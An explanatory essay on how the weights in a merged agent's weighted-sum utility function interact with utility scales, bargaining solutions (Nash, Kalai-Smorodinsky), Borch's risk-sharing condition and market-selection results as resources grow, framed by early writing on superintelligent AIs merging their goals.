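# How the weights in a merged agent's utility function shift as resources and possible outcomes grow

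## What a weight in a merged agent's utility function measures

An agent's utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Two agents with different utility functions can cooperate by trading, or they can go further and merge, handing over what they own to one new agent that acts on a compromise between their goals. The usual proposal for the compromise is a weighted sum. The new agent multiplies each party's utility by a number, called that party's weight, and adds the two results. This sum is the compromise utility function, and the new agent picks whatever makes its expected value largest.

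Utility has no natural unit, so a weight has meaning only together with the scale of the utility it multiplies. A weight of 0.4 does not give a party 40 percent of the future. People often choose the scale by looking at the outcomes achievable at the time, but technology and new resources later make other outcomes possible. This raises the questions of whether the weights should change in response and who gains if they do. Economists have worked on versions of this problem since 1950, and writers on AI took it up in the 2000s.

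### Merging as an alternative to trade

In *trade or merge?*, a post to SL4, an early mailing list about superintelligent machines, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but must continually keep people working for the firm's goals instead of their own. Dai expected AIs to avoid that difficulty. They would build a third AI, check during construction that it will optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. AIs that can rewrite themselves could instead each adopt the combined function. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, concludes that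 such AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

The best-known illustration is by the essayist Scott Alexander and appears in the *values handshakes* entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. One superintelligence wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they merge into a single agent that makes paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". Merging works better than dividing the universe between them, because the merged agent can use each resource for whichever product it suits better.

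The effect of a 60-40 weighting depends on the scale of each utility function. Suppose each unit of matter makes one paperclip or one thumbtack, and the merged agent maximizes 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks. It will make only paperclips, since each paperclip adds 0.6 and each thumbtack adds 0.4. If the thumbtack AI's utility function instead gives two points per thumbtack, its preferences stay the same, but each thumbtack now adds 0.8 and the merged agent makes only thumbtacks. Alexander's mix is a division of output. With these two utility functions, weights can produce that mix only if a paperclip and a thumbtack add exactly the same amount, and then every other mix is just as good.

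### Expected utility and its free scale

The trick with the points works because expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, derives utility numbers from preferences between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with a person who likes bananas best, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. Bananas are assigned a utility of 1 and coconuts 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability s at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with chance s of a banana and chance 1 − s of a coconut. If the person finds a fair coin flip between a banana and a coconut exactly as good as a strawberry, s is 0.5.

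The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. A person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility if their preferences satisfy a few axioms. The person must be able to rank any two gambles, and the ranking must have no cycles. Mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both sides must never reverse a preference. No outcome can be so good or bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

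The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints is arbitrary. Replacing a utility function u with a·u + b, where a is positive, changes a gamble's expected utility from E to a·E + b, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a utility function as "unique up to positive affine transformation". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the common comparison with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, and both are set by convention. The ratio of two utility differences stays the same under every such rescaling, so if the step from coconut to strawberry is half the step from coconut to banana on one scale, it is half on all of them.

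Suppose grapes become available, and the person prefers them to bananas. If a banana is as good as a 25 percent chance of grapes with a coconut otherwise, we can keep bananas at 1 and set grapes to 1/0.25 = 4, or set grapes to 1 and lower bananas to 0.25. Both scales describe the same preferences, so a lone agent would make the same choices with either. But in a merged agent, if this party moves to the second scale and the weights don't change, every difference among the old fruits counts a quarter as much as before.

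So "equal weights" means nothing until someone has chosen a scale for each party, and a careless choice of scale can settle the outcome. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on combining utility functions, describes a person who can create one new being or a thousand and is unsure between two moral theories, one that values average well-being and one that values the total. If the person simply adds up the two theories' numbers, the total view determines the choice, however unlikely the person thinks it is, because its numbers are bigger. If we add an option to create ten thousand beings and a theory whose values grow exponentially with population, that theory determines the choice instead.

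### Harsanyi's theorem, and the weights it leaves open

The main justification for using a weighted sum is a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves gives its conditions in a modern form in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Every individual's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory, and so does the group's. The group also respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group does too, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does the group. Any group that meets these conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

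Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. On the group's scale, bananas for both count 1 and coconuts for both count 0. Let z be the group's utility for the outcome where Ann has an apple and Bob a strawberry, and compare two coin flips:

- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
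- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Both coin flips give Ann a half chance of an apple and Bob a half chance of a strawberry. Each of them is indifferent between the flips, so by unanimity the group is too. The flip that pairs the apple with the strawberry has utility z/2 for the group. To value the other flip, let w be the group's utility when Ann has a banana and Bob a coconut, and v its utility when Ann has a coconut and Bob a banana. When Bob has a coconut, only Ann's preferences matter, so an apple for her has utility a·w for the group. Similarly, when Ann has a coconut, a strawberry for Bob has utility s·v. The second flip therefore has utility (a·w + s·v)/2. Since the group is indifferent between the flips, z = a·w + s·v.

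Ann's weight w is the value to the group of moving her from the bottom of her scale to the top while Bob stays at the bottom of his. If we put a different fruit at the top of Ann's scale, w changes, even though Ann's and the group's preferences stay the same.

The theorem does not supply the weights, so Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add further axioms to determine them. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that nobody can separate the weights from the utilities by observing a merged agent's choices, because a large weight on a utility written in small numbers leads to the same choices as a small weight on one written in large numbers. This problem is specific to the plain weighted sum. Mononen proves that if a group instead judged each option by the lowest of several weighted sums, and the sets of weights varied enough,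 its choices would reveal both the weights and the relative scales.

Harsanyi didn't think this defeated the project. In 1955 he argued that a rational and impartial person must act as if they compared different people's utilities, even where the facts don't settle the comparison. His later dictionary entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008), explains that utilities must be in the same units before anyone can add them. Their zero points make no difference, because adding a constant to one party's utility raises the total for every option equally. The unsettled comparison is a real problem for moral philosophy, and Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism. Merging agents are in an easier position, at least in principle, because they only need to find weights that both will accept and don't need to know whose well-being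 is greater.

The theorem still holds approximately when the group slightly violates unanimity. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves that if the group never ranks an option more than ε below one that nobody likes better, its utility function lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the expected utility condition in 1967. Suppose one outcome gives everything to the first party, another gives everything to the second, and the group is indifferent between them. Expected utility theory then requires the group to be indifferent between either outcome and a coin flip to choose one, though the flip looks fairer. Parties who care about this kind of fairness would want to include it in their utility functions before they merge.

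Differences in belief are a bigger problem for fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't make this bet, because the color doesn't affect anyone's utility. The weights have to shift toward whoever predicted the color better. Dai suggests in a closing note that the merged AI should average the parties' probabilities as well as their utilities, but that would fail here too.

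Critch and Russell's paper also explains the weights geometrically. Each policy is a point on a graph, with the first party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. Because the agent can choose between policies at random, the points fill a convex shape. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative helps one party without hurting the other. The point for such a policy must lie on the shape's upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The ratio of the weights sets the slope of that line, and so the rate at which the merged agent trades one party's utility for the other's. With weights of 1 and 4, it will give up at most four units of the first party's utility to gain one unit of the second's.

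### A linear party and a saturating party

A small example shows how the exchange rate affects the division of resources. Both parties have the same beliefs, so the problem with the cake doesn't arise. The merged agent has R units of resources. It spends x on the goals of a linear party, whose utility is x, and y on those of a saturating party, whose utility is y/(1+y), with x + y = R.

The two parties differ in their attitude to risk. The linear party is indifferent between one unit for certain and a coin flip between two units and nothing. The saturating party gets a utility of 1/2 from one unit, 2/3 from two and 3/4 from three, and its utility never reaches 1. A coin flip between nothing and any amount is therefore worth less than 1/2 to it, so it would refuse to trade one sure unit for the flip.

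Let k be the saturating party's weight divided by the linear party's. Only this ratio matters, so the merged agent maximizes

x + k · y/(1+y).

One more unit for the linear party always adds 1 to the sum. A little more for the saturating party adds at the rate k/(1+y)², which falls as y grows. The best split is where the two rates meet, at (1+y)² = k, which gives

y = √k − 1.

The saturating party gets nothing if k is 1 or less, and all R units if the formula gives a value above R. With R = 3 and k = 4, the linear party gets 2 units and the saturating party gets 1.

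The feasible set is all the outcomes the merged agent could bring about at a given time, here every way of dividing R or fewer units. Peitler and Schlag distinguish such a set from the wider set of alternatives that are conceivable in the setting but may not be available now. When R grows, some outcomes that were only conceivable become feasible.

### Equal weights, equal shares, equal satisfaction

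People who call a merger "balanced" may mean the weights, the division of resources, or how satisfied each party is by its own measure. A natural measure of satisfaction is the utility a party gains over having no resources, divided by what it would gain from having all of them. Because this is a ratio of differences, rescaling the party's utility function doesn't change it. With R = 3, the linear party's utility could reach at most 3, and the saturating party's at most 3/4.

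| k | Linear party gets | Saturating party gets | Linear party's satisfaction | Saturating party's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 6.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 16 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 100% |

Equal weights leave the saturating party with nothing. Equal satisfaction requires weighting that party 4 times as heavily as the other, and equal shares require 6.25 times. The result for equal weights also depends on how the utilities are scaled. Rewriting the saturating party's utility as 100·y/(1+y) leaves its preferences unchanged, but equal weights then give it all 3 units, as k = 100 did before. So a weight describes the deal only to someone who also knows the scales, unlike the entries for resources and satisfaction, which describe it directly.

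The saturating party's satisfaction could also be measured against its utility's upper bound of 1. By that standard, the split of 2 and 1 leaves it half satisfied, not two-thirds. The linear party's utility has no upper bound, so a measure that covers both parties has to use the best feasible outcome, which changes with R.

### Three policies for a growing feasible set

Suppose the parties merged when R = 3 and k = 4, and R then increases. They could have planned for this in three ways.

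**Fixed weights** don't change after the merger. The parties may have bargained over them beforehand, for instance by the rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The formula for y doesn't include R, so at k = 4 the saturating party gets 1 unit whether the total is 3 units or 3,000.

**Renormalized weights** change whenever the feasible set does. The parties agree on a procedure for scaling their utilities and rerun it each time, which changes k. Range normalization, for example, sets each party's worst feasible outcome to 0 and its best to 1, while variance normalization scales each utility to have a variance of 1 over some chosen distribution of outcomes.

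A **conditional agreement** is a deal, made before the parties know R, that sets what each party gets for each possible value of R. For example, it might give the saturating party 1 unit if R is 3 and 10 units if R is 3,000. Because neither party knows R yet, each can accept a worse result in one case in return for a better result in the other.

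## 1950 to 1968: bargained weights held fixed while resources grow

The oldest formal way to choose fixed weights is a theory of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating and must agree on one of many possible bargains. He assumed that they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes. If they fail to agree, each gets what they would have had without cooperation, which is called the disagreement point. Nash set both utilities to 0 at that point, so only the units of each utility are still arbitrary.

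### Nash's solution

Nash did not model offers and counteroffers. He listed conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, give the conditions in their modern form:

- Changing the units of either party's utility doesn't change the bargain, just as it shouldn't matter whether people weigh a cake in kilograms or pounds before dividing it.
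- No other available bargain is better for both parties.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- If the parties would pick some bargain from a large set, they also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it.

The rule that follows is to choose the bargain that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

The proof starts with the bargain that has the largest product of gains, in units that make each party's gain there 1. No available bargain can have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery that gave it a small probability and the first bargain the rest, and the product of their expected gains would exceed the maximum of 1. The available bargains therefore all fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains also sum to at most 2. By symmetry and efficiency,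 the parties would choose a gain of 1 each from the larger set. That bargain is also in the original set, so by the last condition they choose it there too.

The last condition, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the disputed one. Nash defended it by saying that parties who would settle on a certain bargain should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the others. Critics have attacked the condition since 1957, and Kapeller and Steinerberger suspect that Nash's rule is popular because it is easy to calculate. A rival solution by Kalai and Smorodinsky replaces this condition with another. When new outcomes become available and the parties bargain again, the condition implies only that they will either keep the old bargain or move to one of the new outcomes.

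### The weights Nash's solution implies

A merged agent maximizes a sum, not a product, but the proof shows how to get from one to the other. In units where each party gains 1, the agreed bargain also has the largest possible sum of gains. To get those units, we divided each party's utility by its gain. In the original units, the bargain therefore maximizes

u₁/g₁ + u₂/g₂,

where g₁ and g₂ are the gains the parties agreed on. Each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. If someone rewrites a party's utility in numbers 100 times as large, the gain also becomes 100 times as large and the weight a hundredth of what it was, so the merged agent's choices stay the same. At the moment of the merger, this takes care of the problem of arbitrary units.

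In Nash's example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash lists what each item is worth to each of them. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades everything but the box for everything but Jack's hat, which gains Bill 12 and Jack 5. The implied weights are 1/12 and 1/5, and a merged agent that used them to assign each item separately would arrive at the same swap. The ball is the closest decision. It is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so equal weights would leave it with Bill, but the implied weights give it to Jack because 2/12 is less than 1/5.

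Now take the linear party and the saturating party with R = 3, and suppose that each gets nothing if they disagree. Nash's product is

(3 − y) · y/(1+y),

which is largest when y² + 2y = 3, so y = 1. The linear party gets 2 units and gains 2, and the saturating party gets 1 unit and gains 1/2. The weights are 1/2 and 2, so k is 4.

A different disagreement point would have produced different weights. Suppose the parties would otherwise fight over the 3 units, the winner would take everything, and the linear party has a 60 percent chance of winning. Without a deal, the linear party then expects a utility of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the saturating party expects 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3. Maximizing the product of the gains over these amounts gives the saturating party only 0.77 units, with k at about 3.14. If the weights are fixed, the odds of this hypothetical fight keep affecting the division long after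 they stop being relevant.

### The same weights with more resources

Suppose that the parties merge with k = 4 and the total later rises to 99 units, and then to 9,999.

| R | Linear party gets | Saturating party gets | Saturating party's share | Saturating party's utility | Saturating party's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 99 | 98 | 1 | 1% | 0.5 | 51% |
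| 9,999 | 9,998 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 50% |

The saturating party gets none of the increase, because giving it a second unit would add only about 0.67 to the compromise utility function, while giving that unit to the linear party adds 1.

The saturating party's share falls toward zero, but its utility stays the same as on the day of the merger. Its satisfaction falls from 67 to 50 percent because its best feasible utility has risen from 3/4 to almost 1. The linear party's satisfaction rises from 67 to 99.99 percent.

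Fixed weights look better for the saturating party when resources shrink. If the total drops from 3 units to 1, the saturating party still gets its full unit and the linear party gets nothing. So the saturating party has first claim on one unit, and the linear party gets whatever is left.

### Borch's reinsurance treaties

The same pattern appeared in insurance. *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties*, published by the economist Karl Borch in 1960, analyzes two insurance companies that negotiate how to share the claims against them. Each company has funds and a portfolio of contracts, and neither knows how large its claims will be. A treaty specifies how much each pays for every possible combination of claims. Borch proved that a treaty is Pareto-optimal if one company's marginal utility, meaning the utility it would get from a little more money, is always the same multiple k of the other's. What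 each company pays then depends only on the total claims, not on whose customers suffered the losses.

Our two parties show why k has to be the same in every case. Suppose R is equally likely to be 3 or 99, and a plan gives the saturating party 1 unit in the poor case and 4 in the rich case. Its marginal utility is 1/(1+y)², which is 1/4 at 1 unit and 1/25 at 4 units, so it would give up six small slices of resources in the rich case for one more slice in the poor case. The linear party values every slice equally, so it would come out five slices ahead. The plan is wasteful because both parties would gain from this trade, and the same is true of any plan that uses different values of k in different cases, provided both parties receive something in each.

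Borch noticed that the form of the treaty depends only on the companies' utility functions. The probabilities of claims matter only for choosing k, which he did using Nash's product. One of his examples pairs a cautious company, whose marginal utility falls steadily as its money increases, with a company whose utility is linear. In the optimal treaty, the linear company takes over all the claims and the cautious company keeps a constant sum.

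Suppose the cautious company's utility from having w left after claims is 30w − w², which rises until w reaches 15. If it expects to have 10 left, with a variance of 32, both companies gain when it instead gets a guaranteed sum between 7.45 and 10. Maximizing Nash's product gives 8.67. If the variance is 64, the guaranteed sum falls to 7.64. Borch explains that a company more anxious to get rid of its risk has to pay more to do so.

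Borch's companies consider every possible total when they choose k, but the parties in the table considered only a total of 3 units when they chose theirs, and they didn't expect the growth. Their division of 9,999 units is still Pareto-optimal. But they bargained over only the first 3, so the argument that the result is a fair bargain applies only to those.

### How an extra unit is divided

Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, extended the condition to any number of companies. Each company's marginal utility, multiplied by its weight, must equal the same number. His later survey, *A Theory of Insurance Premiums* (1985), credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with reaching essentially the same result earlier. It also derives what happens to an extra unit.

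Let yᵢ(R) be the amount that party i gets when the total is R, and let wᵢ be its weight. The condition is

wᵢ · uᵢ′(yᵢ(R)) = m(R),

where u′ is marginal utility and m(R) is the same for everyone. Differentiating both sides with respect to R gives

wᵢ · uᵢ″(yᵢ) · yᵢ′(R) = m′(R).

If we divide the second equation by the first, the weight disappears:

yᵢ′(R) = Tᵢ · (−m′(R)/m(R)), where Tᵢ = −uᵢ′(yᵢ)/uᵢ″(yᵢ).

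Economists call Tᵢ party i's risk tolerance. It is the number of additional units that would reduce the party's marginal utility to zero if marginal utility kept falling at its current rate. The parties' shares of an extra unit must add up to 1, so party i's share is its risk tolerance divided by the sum of all the parties' risk tolerances.

The weights affect this division only indirectly, through the amounts the parties already have. The saturating party's tolerance is (1+y)/2, which is 1 when it has 1 unit. The linear party's marginal utility never falls, so its tolerance is infinite and it gets every extra unit. A higher weight would have given the saturating party a larger constant amount, but no finite weight would give it a lasting share of the growth.

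### The merged agent's own attitude to risk

The economist Robert Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) studies groups whose members make a common decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. Wilson wanted to know when such a group, which he called a syndicate, has a utility function and probabilities of its own, so that an outsider could treat it as one person. He had already solved a special case in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), where he found that the group does act like one individual and gave formulas for deriving that individual's attitudes from the members'.

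For our two parties with k = 4, the first unit of resources goes entirely to the saturating party, so the group's utility from a total of R is 4R/(1+R) when R is at most 1. Above 1 unit, the saturating party contributes a constant 4 × 1/2 = 2 and the linear party contributes R − 1, so the group's utility is R + 1. Suppose the merged agent has 3 units, which give the group a utility of 4, and can bet them all on a coin flip. It accepts only if winning would leave it with more than 7 units. The linear party alone would accept for anything above 6, while the saturating party alone would refuse whatever the prize.

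So the linear party largely determines how the merged agent treats risk. When every possible result leaves at least 1 unit, the merged agent cares only about the average, as the linear party would. It becomes more careful only when it risks losing the unit that the saturating party depends on. Borch's 1985 paper shows more generally that a group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances, so one member with infinite tolerance makes the group's tolerance infinite too.

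Wilson also allowed the members to have different beliefs, which makes it harder for the group to act as one person. He concluded that the members would have to use linear sharing, in which each gets a fixed fraction of the payoff plus or minus a constant. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*. Linear sharing is sufficient, but some groups with particular beliefs can act as one person without it. It is necessary only if the group must act as one person whatever its members believe. Linear sharing is a demanding condition because, even with shared beliefs, Borch finds it in his survey only when all the utility functions are exponential or all are powers with the same exponent.

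### Parties whose marginal utility falls at different rates

The linear party is an extreme case, since its marginal utility doesn't fall at all. Economists often use a family of functions in which a party with resources x has marginal utility x^(−γ), where γ is a number, zero or greater, called relative risk aversion. The utility function is linear when γ is 0, a square root when γ is 1/2, and a logarithm when γ is 1. Quadrupling a party's resources halves its marginal utility if γ is 1/2 and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 2.

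With this family, a party with x units has a risk tolerance of x/γ. Suppose the first party has γ₁ and the second has a higher γ₂. Under fixed weights, when the first party's amount rises by 1 percent, the second's rises by γ₁/γ₂ percent, so the second's amount is proportional to the first's raised to the power γ₁/γ₂. Because that power is less than 1, the second party's amount grows without limit but its share falls to zero. The first party's marginal utility falls more slowly, and its share approaches 1. The second party's amount stays constant only if γ₁ is exactly 0.

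Lambrecht and Chen (2019), in *Financial Policies and Internal Governance with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, apply this to investors who run a firm together. The firm maximizes a weighted sum of the investors' lifetime utilities, with weights fixed when they set it up. As the firm grows richer, extra wealth goes increasingly to the least risk-averse investor, and the firm's investment policy approaches the one this investor would choose alone. If the firm loses most of its wealth, the division of wealth and the investment policy both shift toward the most risk-averse investor.

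Lambrecht and Chen give a numerical example in which four investors have γs of 0.5, 0.6, 3 and 9. They describe every payout but the first investor's as capped, but by their own formula all four grow without limit. If the first investor's payout grows a hundredfold, the second's grows about 46-fold, the third's slightly more than doubles, and the fourth's rises by 29 percent. "Capped" fairly describes what the last two investors would notice over any ordinary range of wealth. It is misleading for the second, whose payout grows substantially even as its share shrinks.

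Shares stay constant as resources grow if everyone has the same γ. With logarithmic utilities, each party's share equals its weight (when the weights sum to 1), so two parties with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will split any total 60 to 40. People seem to have this division in mind when they describe a merger by a ratio. But it depends on the shape of the utility functions, and it fails if the parties have different values of γ.

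Lambrecht and Chen also compare merging with investing separately. Merging brings no savings in their model, so investors will join only if the weights leave them at least as well off as they would be alone. Exactly one set of relative weights does this for everybody, and it gives each investor the same payouts as investing alone. The shares would therefore have drifted in the same way without a merger, because the less risk-averse investors would have put more of their money into risky projects and gained more when these did well.

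### Bounded utility is not what decides

A party can do just as badly as the saturating party in the table for 3, 99 and 9,999 units even if its utility has no upper bound. Suppose a party with utility log(1+y) merges with the linear party. The 1 keeps the utility finite at zero, where log y is minus infinity. In one of Borch's examples, a company with utility log y would hand over all its funds to avoid any chance of ruin. The merged agent sets k/(1+y) equal to 1, so y = k − 1. With k = 2, the logarithmic party gets 1 unit whether the total is 3 or 9,999, even though more resources could raise its utility without limit.

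The saturating party does better against a party whose marginal utility falls. Let the other party have utility 2√x, which is also unbounded, and keep k at 4. The two rates now meet where 1/√x = 4/(1+y)², so

y = 2·x^(1/4) − 1.

When the square-root party has 1, 16, and 10,000 units, the saturating party has 1, 3, and 19, respectively. Over this range, the saturating party's share falls from 50 percent to 0.2 percent, while its utility rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Both parties' satisfaction approaches 100 percent as resources grow. Against the linear party, the saturating party's utility stayed at 0.5.

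Both parties may have bounded utility. If the saturating party merges with one whose utility is 1 − e^(−y), the partner's marginal utility falls exponentially, far faster than the saturating party's, so the saturating party's share approaches 1 as resources grow.

| Party whose share approaches 1 | Other party | What the other party gets as R grows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (unbounded) | Logarithmic (unbounded) | A constant amount |
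| Linear (unbounded) | Saturating (bounded) | A constant amount |
| Square-root (unbounded) | Saturating (bounded) | Grows like the fourth root of R |
| Logarithmic (unbounded) | Saturating (bounded) | Grows like the square root of R |
| Saturating (bounded) | Exponential (bounded) | Grows like the logarithm of R |

In each row, the party whose marginal utility falls more slowly takes almost everything. Boundedness matters only because it affects that rate. If a party always likes more resources but with diminishing returns, and its utility has an upper bound, then its marginal utility must eventually fall faster than 1/y. Otherwise the small gains would add up to more than the bound. A logarithmic party's marginal utility falls like 1/y, a square-root party's falls more slowly, and a linear party's stays constant. So a party with bounded utility ends up with a vanishing share against any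 of these three. A party with unbounded utility can also end up with a vanishing share if the other party's marginal utility falls more slowly.

A vanishing share can also leave the saturating party half satisfied in one merger and almost fully satisfied in another.

### When growth is random

Later work in finance tested these limits in markets where total resources rise and fall at random. The results apply to merged agents because each trader in a complete market (one where people can trade on every possible event) buys until its marginal utility is proportional to the price. All traders face the same prices, so their marginal utilities satisfy Borch's condition, and their initial wealth determines the weights.

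Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, showed that only the investor with the lowest "survival index" keeps a share of the market in the long run. Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, write the index as

ρ + γ(μ − σ²/2) + δ²/2.

Here ρ is the investor's discount rate, and γ is relative risk aversion. The economy's average growth rate is μ and its volatility is σ. The investor's error about the growth rate, measured in units of σ, is δ. The share of the investor with the lowest index tends to 1, and every other investor's share tends to 0.

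If investors differ only in risk aversion, the middle term determines which of them prevails. Along a typical path the economy grows at the rate μ − σ²/2, and an investor's marginal utility falls γ times as fast. So the least risk-averse investor prevails if μ is greater than σ²/2, in line with the rule for steady growth, but the formula implies that the most risk-averse investor prevails if μ is smaller. The second case can occur even when the economy grows on average. With average growth of 2 percent a year and a volatility of 30 percent, σ²/2 is 4.5 percent, so the economy shrinks by 2.5 percent a year along a typical path. A few paths with unusually high growth keep the average rising, but on almost every path the total eventually dwindles and the most risk-averse investor ends up with nearly all of what remains.

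Risk attitudes can also outweigh accuracy in the index. Suppose the economy grows by 4 percent a year on average with a volatility of 20 percent, so that μ − σ²/2 is 2 percent. Ignoring discounting, an investor with a γ of 3 and correct beliefs has an index of 0.06. An investor with a γ of 1 who wrongly believes that growth is 9 percent has a lower index, about 0.051, and so takes over the market.

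Cvitanić and colleagues report Yan's finding that selection in the market is very slow. For example, if two investors with γs of 1 and 3 start with equal shares in an economy that grows steadily by 2 percent a year, the total has to grow 15-fold before the first investor's share reaches 90 percent, which takes about 135 years. The shares depend on the factor by which the total has grown, so sudden growth would shift them just as suddenly.

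Growth also has to continue without limit. Cvitanić and colleagues describe earlier work by Sandroni and by Blume and Easley showing that risk attitudes make no difference to who survives in economies whose total resources stay between fixed bounds. This fits the sharing rule, because the shares of two parties with the same beliefs and patience depend only on the total, so neither share can fall to zero while the total stays within bounds.

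Cvitanić and colleagues find that the interest rate on very long loans depends on the investor with the strongest motive to save, who can be someone with almost no share left in the long run. The price of a payment far in the future depends on every path the economy might take, including the rare bad ones where cautious investors hold much more than they do on a typical path. Similarly, the merged agent with 3 units cared about its saturating party mainly when a gamble could leave it with nothing.

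All of these results assume that a party's wants don't change as the economy grows. Muraviev (2011), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, drops this assumption. His investors compare their own consumption with a standard of living that follows the economy's past output. The number β measures the strength of this habit, and an investor with a β of 0 ignores the standard. In a growing economy, the survivor is still the investor with the lowest risk aversion, but the habit now affects that figure. His utility function implies that an investor with risk aversion γ has an effective risk aversion of γ − β(γ − 1) in the long run. An investor with a γ of 5 and a β of 1 therefore has an effective risk aversion of 1, and outlasts an investor with a γ of 2 and no habit. Both have bounded utility, but the first investor's standard rises with the economy, so his marginal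 utility falls much more slowly than a γ of 5 would suggest.

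## 1975 to 1988: bargaining again over a larger set of outcomes

With fixed weights, the saturating party stays at 1 unit because the parties bargained over only the first 3 units. They could instead bargain again under Nash's rule whenever the feasible set grows, so that the weights always fit the available outcomes. But in 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky found that, under this rule, a larger feasible set can leave a party worse off even when it improves that party's options.

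### How growth can hurt a party under Nash's rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. A blog post, *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), sets out the example behind it. Both utilities are 0 at the disagreement point and can reach at most 1. The frontier, meaning the outer edge of the feasible set, consists of straight lines between a few corners, because the parties can agree on lotteries. Each corner gives the first party's utility and then the second's:

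- Before growth: (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0).
- After growth: (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0).

Before growth, the product of the gains is largest at the middle corner, so each party gets 0.75. Growth moves the frontier outward, so the second party could now get 0.775 if the first still took 0.75. When the first party gets x, the second can get 1 − 0.3x. But the product x(1 − 0.3x) keeps rising until x reaches 1, so Nash's rule gives the first party 1 and the second 0.7.

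Before growth, each further unit of utility for the first party would have reduced the second party's utility by 3 units, so the bargain stopped at the corner. After growth, the reduction is only 0.3 units, which is why the second party loses.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent the second party's utility from falling from 0.75 to 0.7. A merged agent picks (0.75, 0.75) before growth only if the second party's weight is between one third of the first party's and three times it, and every pair of weights in that range leads to (1, 0.7) after growth. Repeating Nash's bargain raises the second party's relative weight from 1 to 1/0.7, or about 1.43, but that weight would have to exceed 3.33 to change the result.

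### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other conditions and replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition. Suppose the first party's best possible utility stays the same, and the second party can now get at least as much as before at every level of utility the first might demand. Then the second party must not end up with less.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, describes how to find it. First, find each party's ideal utility, the most it could get from any bargain that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. Then draw a line from the disagreement point to the point where both parties have their ideals, which usually isn't feasible. The solution is the last feasible point on that line. There, each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

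(u₁ − d₁)/(e₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(e₂ − d₂),

where u is a party's utility under the bargain, d its utility at the disagreement point and e its ideal.

In the example, both ideals are 1 before and after growth, so the parties get equal utilities. Both gain a little from growth, going from 0.75 each to about 0.77, which is found by solving u = 1 − 0.3u.

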